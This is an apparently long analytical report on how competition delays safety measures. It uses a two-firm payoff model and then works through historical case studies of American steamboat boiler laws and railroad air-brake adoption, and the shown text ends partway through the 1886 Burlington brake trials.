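# Competitive pressure and late safety measures in fast-moving technologies

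## How competition can reduce spending on safety

New technologies often come into wide use before the devices, tests and rules that make them safe. A common explanation is competition: firms, laboratories or governments racing to develop a technology put off the work of making it safe, and lawmakers step in after an accident. The seven cases in this report partly test that explanation, and not all of them fit it. They are steamboat boilers and railroad brakes in the nineteenth century, nuclear weapons and civilian reactors after 1945, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) in the 1970s, commercial software, and the most capable AI systems of this decade.

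Competitive pressure is what a developer, whether a company, a laboratory or a state, expects to gain by being faster or cheaper than its rivals and to lose by falling behind. Underinvestment is spending less on safety or control than would be best if one counts the harm to everyone. A developer that spends a great deal may still be underinvesting, while one that skips a precaution may not be, because some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent.

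A safety measure is a device, test, procedure or design choice that makes accidental harm less likely or less severe, such as a car's seat belt. A control measure, such as a car's ignition lock, keeps a technology from acting, or people from using it, without authorization. The two address different problems, so a developer can neglect either while taking great care over the other. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper written at the AI company OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) draw a similar distinction between safe systems, which reliably work as intended, and secure systems, which offer little room for misuse or subversion.

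A safety norm is a shared expectation about safe practice. It can be a custom, a professional standard, a voluntary pledge or a law. For example, the seat belt is a safety measure, and the law requiring one in every new car is a norm. Many years can pass between the two.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are developing the same product for a market worth 100. If both test carefully or both rush, they finish together and take 50 each. If only one rushes, it takes all 100. Rushing carries an expected harm of 40, for example a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that costs 4,000. The firm that rushed bears 4 of the 40, through lost sales, fines and lawsuits, and people outside both firms bear the other 36.

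That 36 is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity causing it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A failure could have hurt the cars' buyers, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had not bought the cars and so could not have switched to another carmaker.

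| What the firm does | Its share of the prize | Its payoff if it bears 4 of the harm | Its payoff if it bears all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, and the rival tests | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rushes, and the rival tests | 100 | 96 | 60 |
| Tests, and the rival rushes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rushes, and the rival rushes | 50 | 46 | 10 |

In the column where the firm bears 4, rushing brings a firm 96 rather than 50 if its rival tests, and 46 rather than 0 if its rival rushes. Each firm therefore does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. When both rush, neither gains an advantage over the other, and each ends with 46 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had tested. Outsiders carry an expected harm of 72 because there are now two rushed products.

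A firm with no rival would test, even though it still bears only a tenth of the harm. It collects the whole prize either way, so it gets 100 by testing and 96 by rushing. This result depends on testing costing nothing except time. If testing also cost 10, the firm would get 90 by testing and 96 by rushing. It would rush, and society would lose 40 to save 10. An externality can therefore cause underinvestment in safety even without competition.

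Both firms still rush even if each pays for all the harm it causes, so that nobody outside the firms bears any cost. With the full 40 charged to it, a firm gets 60 by rushing and 50 by testing if its rival tests. If its rival rushes, it gets 10 by rushing and 0 by testing. Both therefore rush, and each ends up with 10. Rushing always wins a firm 50 more of the prize, either by raising its share from 50 to 100 or by keeping it from falling from 50 to 0. That 50 is the competitive pressure in the example. Testing becomes the better choice only when the expected harm that the firm itself must pay for exceeds 50.

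These two causes call for different remedies, though people often treat them as one. Making developers pay for the harm they do to outsiders deals with the externality, and it also ends the race if the harm is large enough relative to the prize. With a prize of 1,000, the threshold for ending the race would rise from 50 to 500. Firms also can't pay more than they have, so, as Askell and colleagues point out, they may give too little weight to catastrophes whose cost exceeds their ability to pay. In the example, a firm with assets of 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of an accident has an expected loss of at most 10, whether the accident would cost 4,000 or 400,000.

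A rule that binds both firms addresses the race directly. Each firm gets 50 with the rule and 46 without it, so both should want it, even a firm that would rush if the rule lapsed. Each would gain 4 from the rule but 46 from being the only one to break it, so a promise without enforcement may do little.

The economist Thomas Schelling described such a case in professional ice hockey, where players who went without helmets bore most of the harm themselves. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report, written after a stick blow to the head badly injured the Boston player Teddy Green. Many players believed that a helmet would slow them down and put them at a disadvantage. One told the magazine that it was foolish to go without, that he did so because the others did, and that everybody would wear a helmet without complaint if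 the league required it. A column on Schelling's work in the Taipei Times (2005) adds that players who skate bareheaded almost always favor a helmet rule when they vote in secret. Besides rivalry, *Newsweek* also reported vanity and fear of ridicule as reasons for not wearing a helmet.

The player went without a helmet because the others did, and presumably would have worn one if they had, whereas the firms in the two-firm example rush even when the rival tests. Schelling reserved the term "prisoner's dilemma" for situations like the firms', in which each side has a best choice that does not depend on the other's, and both would do better if both chose otherwise. Askell and colleagues use a looser definition for AI companies, which requires only that each company benefits from cutting corners given what it expects the others to do. The difference matters for policy. If only the looser definition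 fits, good evidence that rivals are being careful may be enough to make a developer careful too, but in a strict prisoner's dilemma the developer would learn from it only how much it could gain by rushing.

Schelling also asked how many participants must restrain themselves before they benefit from it. With two firms, both must test, because a firm that tests alone ends with nothing. In larger groups, a coalition of only some participants can sometimes benefit its members even while outsiders take advantage of it. But in his whaling example, if enough other ships hunt without limit, the ships that hold back will be no better off for it, however many there are.

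Real developers can choose among many levels of care. This allows a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its standards because the others do or are expected to. Askell and colleagues describe one company cutting its safety work to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others cut theirs to recover their places, which gives the first company reason to cut again. In the extreme case, standards fall until winning is barely worthwhile.

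Competition does not reduce spending on safety everywhere that speed is valuable. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market already make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause, which keeps their standards from falling too low. Firms may also compete on safety when customers want safer products and can recognize them.

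Coming first is also not always worth much. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies of business strategy find that they often do better. If a firm that rushed alone in the example took 52 of the prize and left 48 to its rival, it would gain only 2 by rushing, less than the 4 of harm it would bear, so both firms would test. In the example, only the firms benefit from speed. But a vaccine that arrives a year early may save more people than the skipped tests would have protected, so less testing of such a product is not necessarily underinvestment.

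Economists have developed this argument more fully. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the same two causes in a model of racing AI companies. Some experimental evidence also supports the effect of falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), lagging players leaned more strongly toward the unsafe option.

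### Other reasons a measure comes late

A safety measure can be late for reasons that have little to do with competition. The developers may not have known about the hazard. They may have had no device that worked, or one that worked in a demonstration but failed in daily use. The measure may also have cost too much, which can deter a monopolist as easily as a company with rivals.

Spending on safety may also have been low because several parties shared responsibility and each could leave the expense to another. Askell and colleagues note that it was uncertain who should be liable when an autonomous system injures a member of the public. A manufacturer, a software supplier and an owner can then each wait for the others to pay for safety, even if none of them has a competitor.

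Organized resistance can lengthen any of these delays. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, lists the objections that advocates of control must overcome even when the hazard is well understood: the activity is too small to matter or too valuable to restrict, the proposed rule singles it out unfairly, or no feasible remedy exists. According to the article, advocates often fail in their first one or two attempts and win later, as the activity grows and the remedies improve. Some of these objections are sincere and some are correct, so a firm's opposition to a rule is weak evidence about its motives.

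The British scholar David Collingridge combined two of the ordinary reasons, ignorance and cost, into a single problem. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, he argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing that they exist or will exist, and being able to change the technology to avoid them. Society seldom has both at once. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

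The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's harms often become clear only after the technology has become hard to change. Collingridge used the automobile as an example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 designers could have changed the car easily, but nobody could have foreseen its effects on city air or the effects of lead in gasoline. Seventy years later the harms were plain, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

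The dilemma can arise without competition. A state monopoly that introduced the automobile in 1908 would have known just as little about smog. But competition can make the dilemma worse if rivals rush a design into wide use during the few years when it would have been cheap to change. Scholars disagree about how often the dilemma applies. Croy, for example, thinks that what we know about most technologies falls somewhere between ignorance and certainty.

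### What to ask of each case

Since a bare delay is compatible with all of these explanations, each case needs the same five questions.

- Who was competing, and for what? Two states that fear each other's weapons face a different kind of pressure from two companies that want the same customers.
- What did the developers postpone? It may have been a safety measure, a control measure, or research that would have revealed whether either was necessary.
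- What did people know at the time? The test is whether engineers, operators or officials had described the hazard, and whether a remedy had worked in practice, before the damage was done.
- When did a norm come? A custom within a profession may be decades older than the statute that copies it.
- What did the norm require? A law can demand a particular device, a level of performance, an inspection or only a report, and these ask very different things of a developer.

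Evidence can sometimes show why a safety measure came late. Ignorance is enough to explain the delay if nobody had described the hazard, and the lack of a workable device is enough if inventors kept offering ones that failed. Attributing the delay to competition requires more specific evidence, such as developers who gave their rivals as the reason for waiting, or who took more care when they had no rival to fear.

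These cases are also a biased sample, because people tend to remember and write about boilers that exploded and reactors that melted down, rather than those that ran safely. If 90 of 100 industries were fiercely competitive and ten disasters struck at random, about nine would occur in competitive industries. Someone who read only the ten accident reports would find competition in nearly all of them and might well conclude that it caused the disasters, even though it made no difference.

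Political scientists call this problem selection on the outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Barbara Geddes tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to how they had turned out, and the conclusions changed each time. Cases chosen because they ended in disaster can show how a delay happened, who knew what, and who argued against acting, and a single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that nobody could have known. But they cannot by themselves show that competition caused the disaster. That also requires looking at races that ended without an accident and accidents that happened where there was no race.

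Whether a safety measure is late also depends on the standard of comparison. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, finds that arguments over such bias sometimes get bogged down because the participants disagree about the proper comparison. Similarly, a law that comes thirty years after the first deaths is late by that measure, but it is fairly prompt if the first reliable device appeared only two years before it.

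## Steamboat boilers on American rivers, 1816 to 1860

Steamboats opened the Mississippi and Ohio valleys to settlers and trade. Barges without engines could carry goods economically only downstream, and railroads were not a real alternative until the 1850s. But from about 1816, steamboat boilers began to explode in large numbers. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people across the country by 1848, while the economist David Denault later counted 2,221. Congress passed its first safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852.

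### How a boiler failed

Boats on the calmer rivers of the East mostly ran low-pressure engines, with steam at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch. Western boats needed more power to push against swift currents and a lighter engine to float over shallow riverbeds. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how western builders settled on a high-pressure engine that was light, powerful, cheap to build and easy to repair. It wasted fuel, but fuel was plentiful in the West, while capital and skilled labor were scarce. Early western engines ran at 50 to 125 pounds per square inch, and by the mid-1850s some ran at more than 200.

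A typical boiler was an iron cylinder 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. A boat carried up to seven of them. The fire burned at one end, and its hot gases passed through two iron pipes, called flues, that ran through the water. The water kept the flues from overheating as long as it covered them. It was usually only about an inch deep above the flues, compared with six or seven inches in a low-pressure boiler and about fourteen in a locomotive.

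When a boat stopped at a dock, the crew usually kept the fire going so that they could leave without waiting for steam to build up. But the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the engine did. As steam escaped, the water level fell and exposed the tops of the flues. The hot iron weakened, and the steam could crush a flue or burst the boiler. Passengers or livestock crowding to one side made this more likely, because the tilt drained water from the boilers on the higher side.

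According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), the overwhelming majority of explosions happened at or near docks. The remedy was the "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat was stopped, but it came into wide use only in the years just before 1852.

Besides low water, Bernhardt lists thin or fraudulently stamped iron plate, damage around the rivets and badly braced flues as causes of explosions. High pressure alone explains less than many people at the time believed. Langlois and colleagues note that up to about 1832, low-pressure boiler explosions, mostly in the East, had injured more people than high-pressure ones.

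### Racing, speed and cheap labor

Racing was the popular explanation for boiler explosions. In 1830 a contributor to the *Journal of the Franklin Institute* told of a captain who jumped on his safety valve, which lets steam out when the pressure gets too high, as another boat overtook him. He swore he would beat the other boat or blow up. Passengers bored by long trips often urged captains to race. Some races probably did end in explosions, but most boilers burst while boats were tied up at a dock, which counts against racing as the main cause.

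Competition could still have encouraged crews to keep the fire up at the dock, since this saved time at every stop and let a boat make more trips. But a boat with no rivals would also have gained from this, so the habit alone does not show that rivalry was to blame.

The labor market offers better evidence. W. W. Guthrie, a steamboat engineer who became a government inspector, wrote in 1853 that owners had spent twenty years replacing skilled engineers with young men who worked for less and ran the boats faster. Many of the skilled men went back to the workshops, and others, he wrote, had to act against their own judgment to keep their jobs. If Guthrie was right, competition among owners was lowering the quality of crews. But he was hardly a neutral witness, since skilled engineers stood to gain from any rule that kept lower-paid men out.

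Engineers also had a reason unrelated to rivals for overriding safety devices. A boat that lost power in a swift current could hit the bank, a snag or another boat. Holding down the safety valve gave a burst of power when the engineer most needed it, at the risk of an explosion.

### What people knew before the first law

Most of the main remedies had been proposed by 1824. That year a committee set up by the city of Philadelphia recommended that every boiler have two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and that inspectors test boilers under pressure. Both were French practices. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, Fressoz contrasts the French government, which set safety standards for boilers, with the British, which relied on industrialists to regulate themselves.

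The Pennsylvania legislature ignored the committee's advice, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and several western states followed. Their laws had almost no effect because they covered only travel within each state, and a steamboat could pass through ten states on the lower Mississippi alone.

Engineers and scientists did not yet agree on why boilers burst. Some blamed lightning. Others thought that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and that the hydrogen exploded. A third theory was that cold water flashed into steam at enormous pressure when it struck red-hot iron. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson later compared this gap between use and understanding with the state of software.

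In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people according to Langlois and colleagues, or 40 according to Bernhardt. The Treasury then paid for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, watched water boil in a small test boiler with a glass window and blew up larger boilers in a quarry.

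The team showed that water did not turn into explosive gas in a boiler. When they injected water into hot, dry steam, the pressure dropped, and it dropped further as they added more water. They also showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden jump in pressure. These results suggested that boilers exploded because their iron was too weak to hold ordinary steam pressure, rather than because of mysterious events inside them.

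Ignorance therefore explains part of the delay. But crews already knew from experience that explosions tended to happen when the water was low, even if they could not say why. In 1832, well before the experiments were finished, Congress considered but did not pass a bill that would have provided federally funded inspections and banned crews from building up steam at a stop without enough water. Opponents of regulation appealed to the constitutional protection of property. They also argued, as the Senate Committee on Commerce recorded in 1840, that owners would not neglect safety when accidents hurt their own interests, and that crews had their own lives at stake.

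### Why the Act of 1838 failed

The Senate passed a steamboat safety bill in early 1838. In April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and the House passed the bill soon after. The resulting law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, was the first federal safety regulation.

The Act required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, but the owner called the inspector in and paid him $5 for each inspection, which was his only income from the work. The inspector certified whether, in his opinion, the boiler was sound and fit for use. The Act set no standard for that opinion and required no pressure test. Without one, Langlois and colleagues argue, even a careful look at a boiler was close to useless. Many inspections were not careful, and Bernhardt found that some inspectors collected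 their fees without going near the wharf.

The Act did require the captain, on penalty of a $200 fine, to open the safety valve during stops so that the pressure stayed close to its level under way. But this did not replace the water in the boiler. If anything, letting steam out while the pump stood still would have lowered the water further.

Congress also tried to make owners pay for accidents. If a boiler burst, the courts were to presume negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. This could have corrected the externality, since victims no longer had to prove what had gone wrong inside a wrecked boiler, but few sued. Lawsuits were less accepted than they are now, and many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labor.

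Criticism of the Act began almost at once. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced bills to change it in 1844 (*H. R. 71*) and 1848 (*H. R. 254*). Western boat owners wanted a new inspection system, partly so that the government would pay for it, while owners on the East Coast tended to oppose one.

### What changed in 1852

A series of explosions, fires and collisions between 1847 and 1852 gave reformers another chance. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths from seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the new law. That figure looks too high, or may include other accidents, because Langlois and colleagues' data imply about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

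Congress's Act of August 30, 1852, replaced the old system for passenger boats and took effect on the western rivers early the next year. The government now paid the inspectors, and nine supervising inspectors oversaw their work. Every year an inspector had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to a test pressure, which for high-pressure boilers was one and a half times the working limit. For a new boiler of the standard size, the limit was 110 pounds per square inch and the test pressure 165. Because water barely compresses, a weak boiler would leak or split during the test without the violence of a steam explosion.

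The Act also addressed low water at the dock by requiring boats to have a water supply that worked whether or not they were moving and kept at least four inches of water above the flues. Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, and builders had to use iron plate stamped with its quality. Langlois and colleagues write that the Act required a locked safety valve, but under its text inspectors could put one valve beyond the crew's control if they thought it necessary. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped the rule that presumed negligence after an explosion.

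In their first three months, the inspectors at Louisville certified 72 vessels and licensed 176 pilots and 263 engineers and assistants. But Bernhardt found that boats usually ran at boiler pressures of 175 to 200 pounds per square inch, and that the inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170.

### Did the law make the boats safer?

The best-known account of these laws is historian John G. Burke's 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*. According to Burke, an unregulated system failed, and scientists, engineers and a public outraged by the deaths pushed a reluctant country into regulation. He argued that the explosions wore down the belief that an entrepreneur's "enlightened self-interest" was enough to protect the public.

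Langlois and colleagues asked whether the unregulated system had been failing. They combined Denault's corrected records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew had traveled. The table gives their rates for selected years and the numbers of explosions and deaths those rates imply.

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per million person-miles |
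|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 30 | 0.080 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 282 | 0.024 |
| 1845 | 1,031 | 13 | 84 | 0.013 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 16 | 238 | 0.008 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 111 | 0.002 |

Between 1825 and 1852 the number of explosions a year quadrupled, but travel grew forty-fold, so the risk per mile fell by about 90 percent. Both accounts can therefore be partly right, since explosions and deaths increased even as travel became much safer for each passenger. By 1852 the death rate from steamboat explosions was lower than the death rate from American car travel in the mid-1920s, although the steamboat figure leaves out fires and collisions, and the car figure is per vehicle-mile.

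Part of the improvement came from carrying more people farther on each boat. Person-miles per ton of shipping nearly tripled between 1825 and 1852. But yearly explosions per 100,000 tons also fell by about 70 percent, from 35 to 10, before the second law.

To separate the laws' effects from the general trend, the three economists ran a regression on the logarithm of the annual explosion rate from 1825 to 1860. They controlled for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, and added a marker for the years from 1853 on. Its coefficient was −1.05, or about 65 percent fewer explosions than the other factors would predict. The drop in deaths was about 83 percent. A marker for the 1838 law was never statistically significant.

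They then projected the earlier pattern forward. For 1853 they expected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles without the new law, and the actual figure was 0.0022. Over the eight years to 1860, their projections imply about 130 explosions, compared with the 47 that happened. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with an expected rate of 0.0037 and an actual rate of 0.0022.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the law. Doctor pumps, glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends were all spreading around 1850, and the law then required or encouraged some of them. When the economists moved the break to other years, they found no significant effect for 1848 or 1850, and a weaker effect for 1854 or 1856 than for the law's actual date. This favors the law over a gradual spread of better equipment as the explanation. But with only 36 yearly figures, and few explosions in most years, the test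 can't separate causes that arrived within two or three years of each other.

The result for 1838 is also weaker than it sounds. The average explosion rate fell by 56 percent from the six years ending in 1838 to the six years after. A steady decline at the 1825 to 1852 rate would by itself account for a fall of about 40 percent, which leaves little to attribute to the law. Still, Langlois and colleagues did not publish the regression that included the 1838 law, so readers cannot tell whether the estimated effect was close to zero or just too uncertain to count.

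Their working paper is a draft and contains small inconsistencies. The explosion rates for 1854 and 1856 differ between its tables, and the mileage figures for 1830 repeat those for 1828. A further test of whether the pattern changed after 1852 seems to contain a sign error, but correcting it does not change the conclusion. More surprisingly, Denault's 1993 thesis had concluded, according to Bernhardt, that nobody could show that the inspection service had reduced deaths and injuries, yet the paper he co-wrote a year later found a large effect.

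Langlois and colleagues credit many small improvements by boilermakers and crews for making the boats safer before 1852. They also suggest that fewer owners per boat meant closer supervision, but their figures support this only late in the period. The share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 percent in 1830 to 32 percent in 1840, before falling to 14 percent in 1860.

They end by suggesting that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their evidence for this is thin. The Franklin Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies and was little known on the rivers. Its findings circulated widely from 1849, when the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a study that quoted it at length. By then, most of the fall in the explosion rate that preceded the second law had happened. The research did help shape the law, which is the only cause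 whose effect they measured directly.

A falling accident rate also doesn't show that owners were spending enough on safety. If a yearly water test and a working pump could prevent more than half of the remaining explosions, owners had probably been passing up precautions worth buying. We can't be sure without knowing what the precautions cost, which the regression doesn't measure.

### Why owners supported licensing

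Many owners wanted the government to license engineers, even though each owner could save money by hiring an unqualified man. In a footnote, Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have offered owners a way out of a prisoner's dilemma, since all of them might be better off if nobody could hire unqualified men. If so, licensing was the kind of binding rule that both firms in the two-firm example should want.

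The same footnote gives a simpler motive. Licensing moved some of the cost of training and choosing engineers onto the government and the engineers themselves. Owners may also have had trouble telling a good engineer from a bad one. Engineers in Cincinnati complained in 1843 that incompetent men got responsible posts by "telling a fine story". A license would have helped even an owner with no competitors avoid such men. These motives don't rule out the prisoner's dilemma, but the owners' support for licensing is not enough to establish it.

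Bernhardt gives the engineers a larger part than Burke did. Their associations, which formed in the 1840s, lobbied for examinations and licenses and sent delegates to Washington while Congress was drafting the law. The engineers wanted safer boats and wanted to win back jobs and status from the men who worked for lower wages. Several engineers became inspectors under the Act.

### The Evans safety guard

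The same engineers fought one of the safety devices that the government promoted under the new law. Cadwallader Evans, the son of a pioneer of the high-pressure engine, had spent about twenty years developing the device, an alarm that used an alloy with a low melting point. The alloy sat in a closed cup touching the flue. If the flue got too hot, the alloy melted and freed a metal stem, which turned and set off the alarm.

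The Act of 1852 required fusible alloys "in a suitable manner" but did not name the Evans guard. William Gouge, a Treasury official who had read Evans's treatise on explosions, became convinced that only the guard's closed cup would work. In an open tube, steam pressure squeezed out the tin and bismuth and left mostly lead, which melted only above 600 degrees. In 1854 he and the Treasury Secretary pressed the supervising inspectors to rule out the other methods. The number of boats with guards rose from about 135 before the Act to between 300 and 400 by 1856, roughly half the western fleet.

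Engineers called the guards "humbug" and tampered with them. Some of their reasons were self-interested. A guard that did part of the engineer's job might make it easier to hire less qualified men, and requiring the device gave its inventor a monopoly. Owners disliked the expense. But engineers also complained that the guard went off constantly or not at all, and Bernhardt concludes that it apparently did not work well. The Treasury spent years trying to produce a more reliable alloy. In 1859 the government prosecuted an engineer for interfering with a guard, but by the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly given up on the device. Its promotion cannot explain the sharp fall in explosions in 1853, because the Treasury began promoting it only in 1854.

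## Air brakes and automatic couplers on American railroads, 1869 to 1900

George Westinghouse patented an air brake for trains in 1869, and Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. Most passenger trains had air brakes within about eight years of Westinghouse's patent. But in 1889 fewer than 8 percent of American freight cars had them, and brakemen still stopped most freight trains by hand. Congress passed a law in 1893 requiring both devices on interstate trains, but it did not take full effect until 1900. Railroad managers could see air brakes working every day on their own passenger trains, so the delay had little to do with not knowing about them.

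### Coupling and braking by hand

Most freight cars had a link-and-pin coupler. The link was an iron loop that fitted into a slot at the end of each car, and a pin dropped from above held it there. A worker had to stand between the cars as they came together and hold up the link to guide it into place, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. Many experienced men had lost fingers this way.

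In 1868 Edward Laughlin, a brakeman with five years' experience, tried to couple two freight cars to a mail car at Ackley, Iowa. The cars were rolling too fast, and a brake rod pierced his stomach. Williams-Searle (1999) tells his story in *Courting Risk* and also cites an 1890 trade magazine on the rule that brakemen should guide the link with a stick. The average brakeman ignored the rule, partly because he feared others would laugh at his lack of skill. Some of Schelling's hockey players went without helmets for much the same reason.

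Braking by hand killed even more men than coupling did. To slow a train, brakemen climbed onto the roofs in any weather, turned a wheel on one car and ran to the next, ducking under bridges. In *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, the economist Mark Aldrich (2001) reports that falls from cars and blows from overhead obstructions killed 3.25 of every thousand American trainmen in 1889, while coupling killed 1.73.

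### How the automatic brake worked

Some railroads first tried a chain that let the engineer set the brakes from the locomotive, but ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, notes that it could control only five cars. Westinghouse's first air brake used a steam-driven pump on the locomotive to send compressed air back through hoses. The engineer applied the brakes by raising the pressure, so if the train broke in two, the detached cars had no working brakes.

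In Westinghouse's later, automatic version, pressure in the train's air pipe kept the brakes off instead of applying them. The pipe ran the length of the train, and each car had its own tank of compressed air, a brake cylinder and a "triple valve" connecting them. To stop, the engineer let air out of the pipe, and the drop in pressure made each triple valve release air from the car's tank into its brake cylinder. If the train broke in two, air escaped from the pipe and the brakes came on automatically.

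For this to work, the pipe had to be continuous. A car without one cut off every car behind it from the engineer's control.

### Why freight trains came later

In the main study of the delay, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (1984), the historian Steven Usselman judges that railroads had almost finished converting passenger trains to air brakes by 1877, though he found no reliable national count before 1888. Linda Hall Library reports that only 7,224 American cars had the automatic brake in 1880, so many passenger cars probably still had the older type. By 1889 about 92 percent of passenger cars had the automatic brake.

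Usselman lists several reasons why freight trains lagged, including technical problems, weaker public pressure, and the time it took for brakemen to organize and for federal regulators to gain power. But he gives the most weight to the way railroads had come to move freight. Just after the Civil War, crews often had to unload goods where one company's tracks ended and reload them onto another's cars. Railroads then began to pass loaded cars from line to line, a practice called interchange. Interchange created obstacles to new equipment that did not exist in the passenger business.

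In 1880 more than 1,100 companies managed over 90,000 miles of American track, according to Glock's *Interchanging Parts* (2024). By 1889 there were about a million freight cars. If a railroad put air brakes on its own cars, they would often be away on other companies' lines or in trains with other companies' cars that lacked air brakes.

A railroad could gain little by adopting air brakes before others did. If crews put trains together at random and 8 percent of cars had air brakes, the first car behind the locomotive would usually lack them, and the engineer could control less than a tenth of a car on average. He could control an average of one car if half of all cars had air brakes, and about nine if nine-tenths did. Crews could improve on this by moving the cars with air brakes to the front, but that took extra work in the yard.

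Automatic couplers had a similar problem, since each needed a matching one on the next car. If half of all cars had the same automatic coupler and trains formed at random, only a quarter of the couplings would be automatic. Inventors offered many designs, and states began to pass laws before the railroads had agreed on a design. In 1884, for example, Massachusetts required safety or automatic couplers on new and newly repaired cars. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, notes that the state laws conflicted, which made them hard for railroads to follow.

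Usselman argues that interchange cost companies some of their independence in judging new technology, since a manager could no longer choose a brake solely because it suited his own line. Most railroads put air brakes on their freight trains only after they had found ways to act together on technical questions. Westinghouse had understood from the start that brakes had to be uniform, but he could not sell many for freight cars until the railroads were able to guarantee that uniformity.

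### Cheap injuries

Railroads also paid little for the injuries that better equipment would have prevented. Courts usually rejected an injured worker's claim if he had accepted the risk, if a fellow employee had caused the accident, or if he was partly at fault. Aldrich cites surveys from about 1900 in which about half of fatal work accidents led to any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's pay. In 1891 Mary Stewart, whose husband had died coupling cars for the Illinois Central, settled a $15,000 lawsuit for $800.

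Aldrich estimates that an employee's death cost a railroad perhaps $200. At that rate, the 1,972 employee deaths reported in 1889 cost the industry about $400,000, or 40 cents per freight car. Injuries added to this, but the total still gave companies little reason to buy new equipment for a million cars. Brakemen and their families bore most of the harm, which is the externality described in the two-firm example.

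Brakes could also pay for themselves by allowing longer and faster trains, but managers disagreed about the size of the gain. In 1884 officials of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy exchanged letters on the question. The economist Albert Fishlow later calculated that air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did, and suggested that railroads had been rational to wait. Usselman replies that Fishlow may be right in hindsight, but managers at the time did not fully understand how the brakes would affect their costs.

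### The lines that moved early

Several western railroads put air brakes on their freight cars years before the law required it. Usselman names the Central Pacific, the Union Pacific, the Santa Fe and the Northern Pacific. By 1891, two years before Congress acted and nine years before the final deadline, 75 to 80 percent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to notes by the historian Richard White published by Stanford University.

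These lines had mountain routes, where a runaway train was a particular danger. Usselman also points out that the western companies had common owners, which made it easier for them to change their equipment at the same time.

Railroads also fitted air brakes early to freight cars in special service. In the early 1870s the Central Pacific sometimes attached cars of fruit, salmon and silk to passenger trains, and the Union Pacific required air brakes on every car in such a train, according to White's notes at Stanford University. The Pennsylvania Railroad bought air brakes for its livestock cars. Livestock was valuable, so the railroad may have wanted to protect the cargo as much as the crew.

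These early adopters are the best evidence for Usselman's explanation. Every railroad had a reason to delay because injuries cost it little, but the lines that could coordinate more easily acted first. The evidence is not conclusive, because these lines also had the steepest routes and so the most to gain from better brakes.

### The Burlington trials and the coupler standard

In 1885 the Master Car-Builders' Association, a body of railroad officials who dealt with the design and repair of cars, helped set up a committee to test brakes. The committee, chaired by Godfrey Rhodes, an official of the Burlington railroad, invited inventors to equip a train of fifty freight cars and bring it to Burlington, Iowa. Lorenzo Coffin, a farmer who had become an Iowa railroad commissioner in 1883, rode in the trains throughout the trials. He described them from memory in *Safety Appliances on the Railroads*,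 published in 1903.

The first trials, in 1886, lasted three weeks, and every brake failed. According to Coffin, the ordinary passenger brake worked well enough on trains of up to 25 or 30 cars. On a 50-car train, an emergency stop produced shocks that could wreck the cars at the back. Usselman explains that air left the pipe only at the front, so the front cars began braking long before the pressure drop reached the rear, and the cars behind ran into them.

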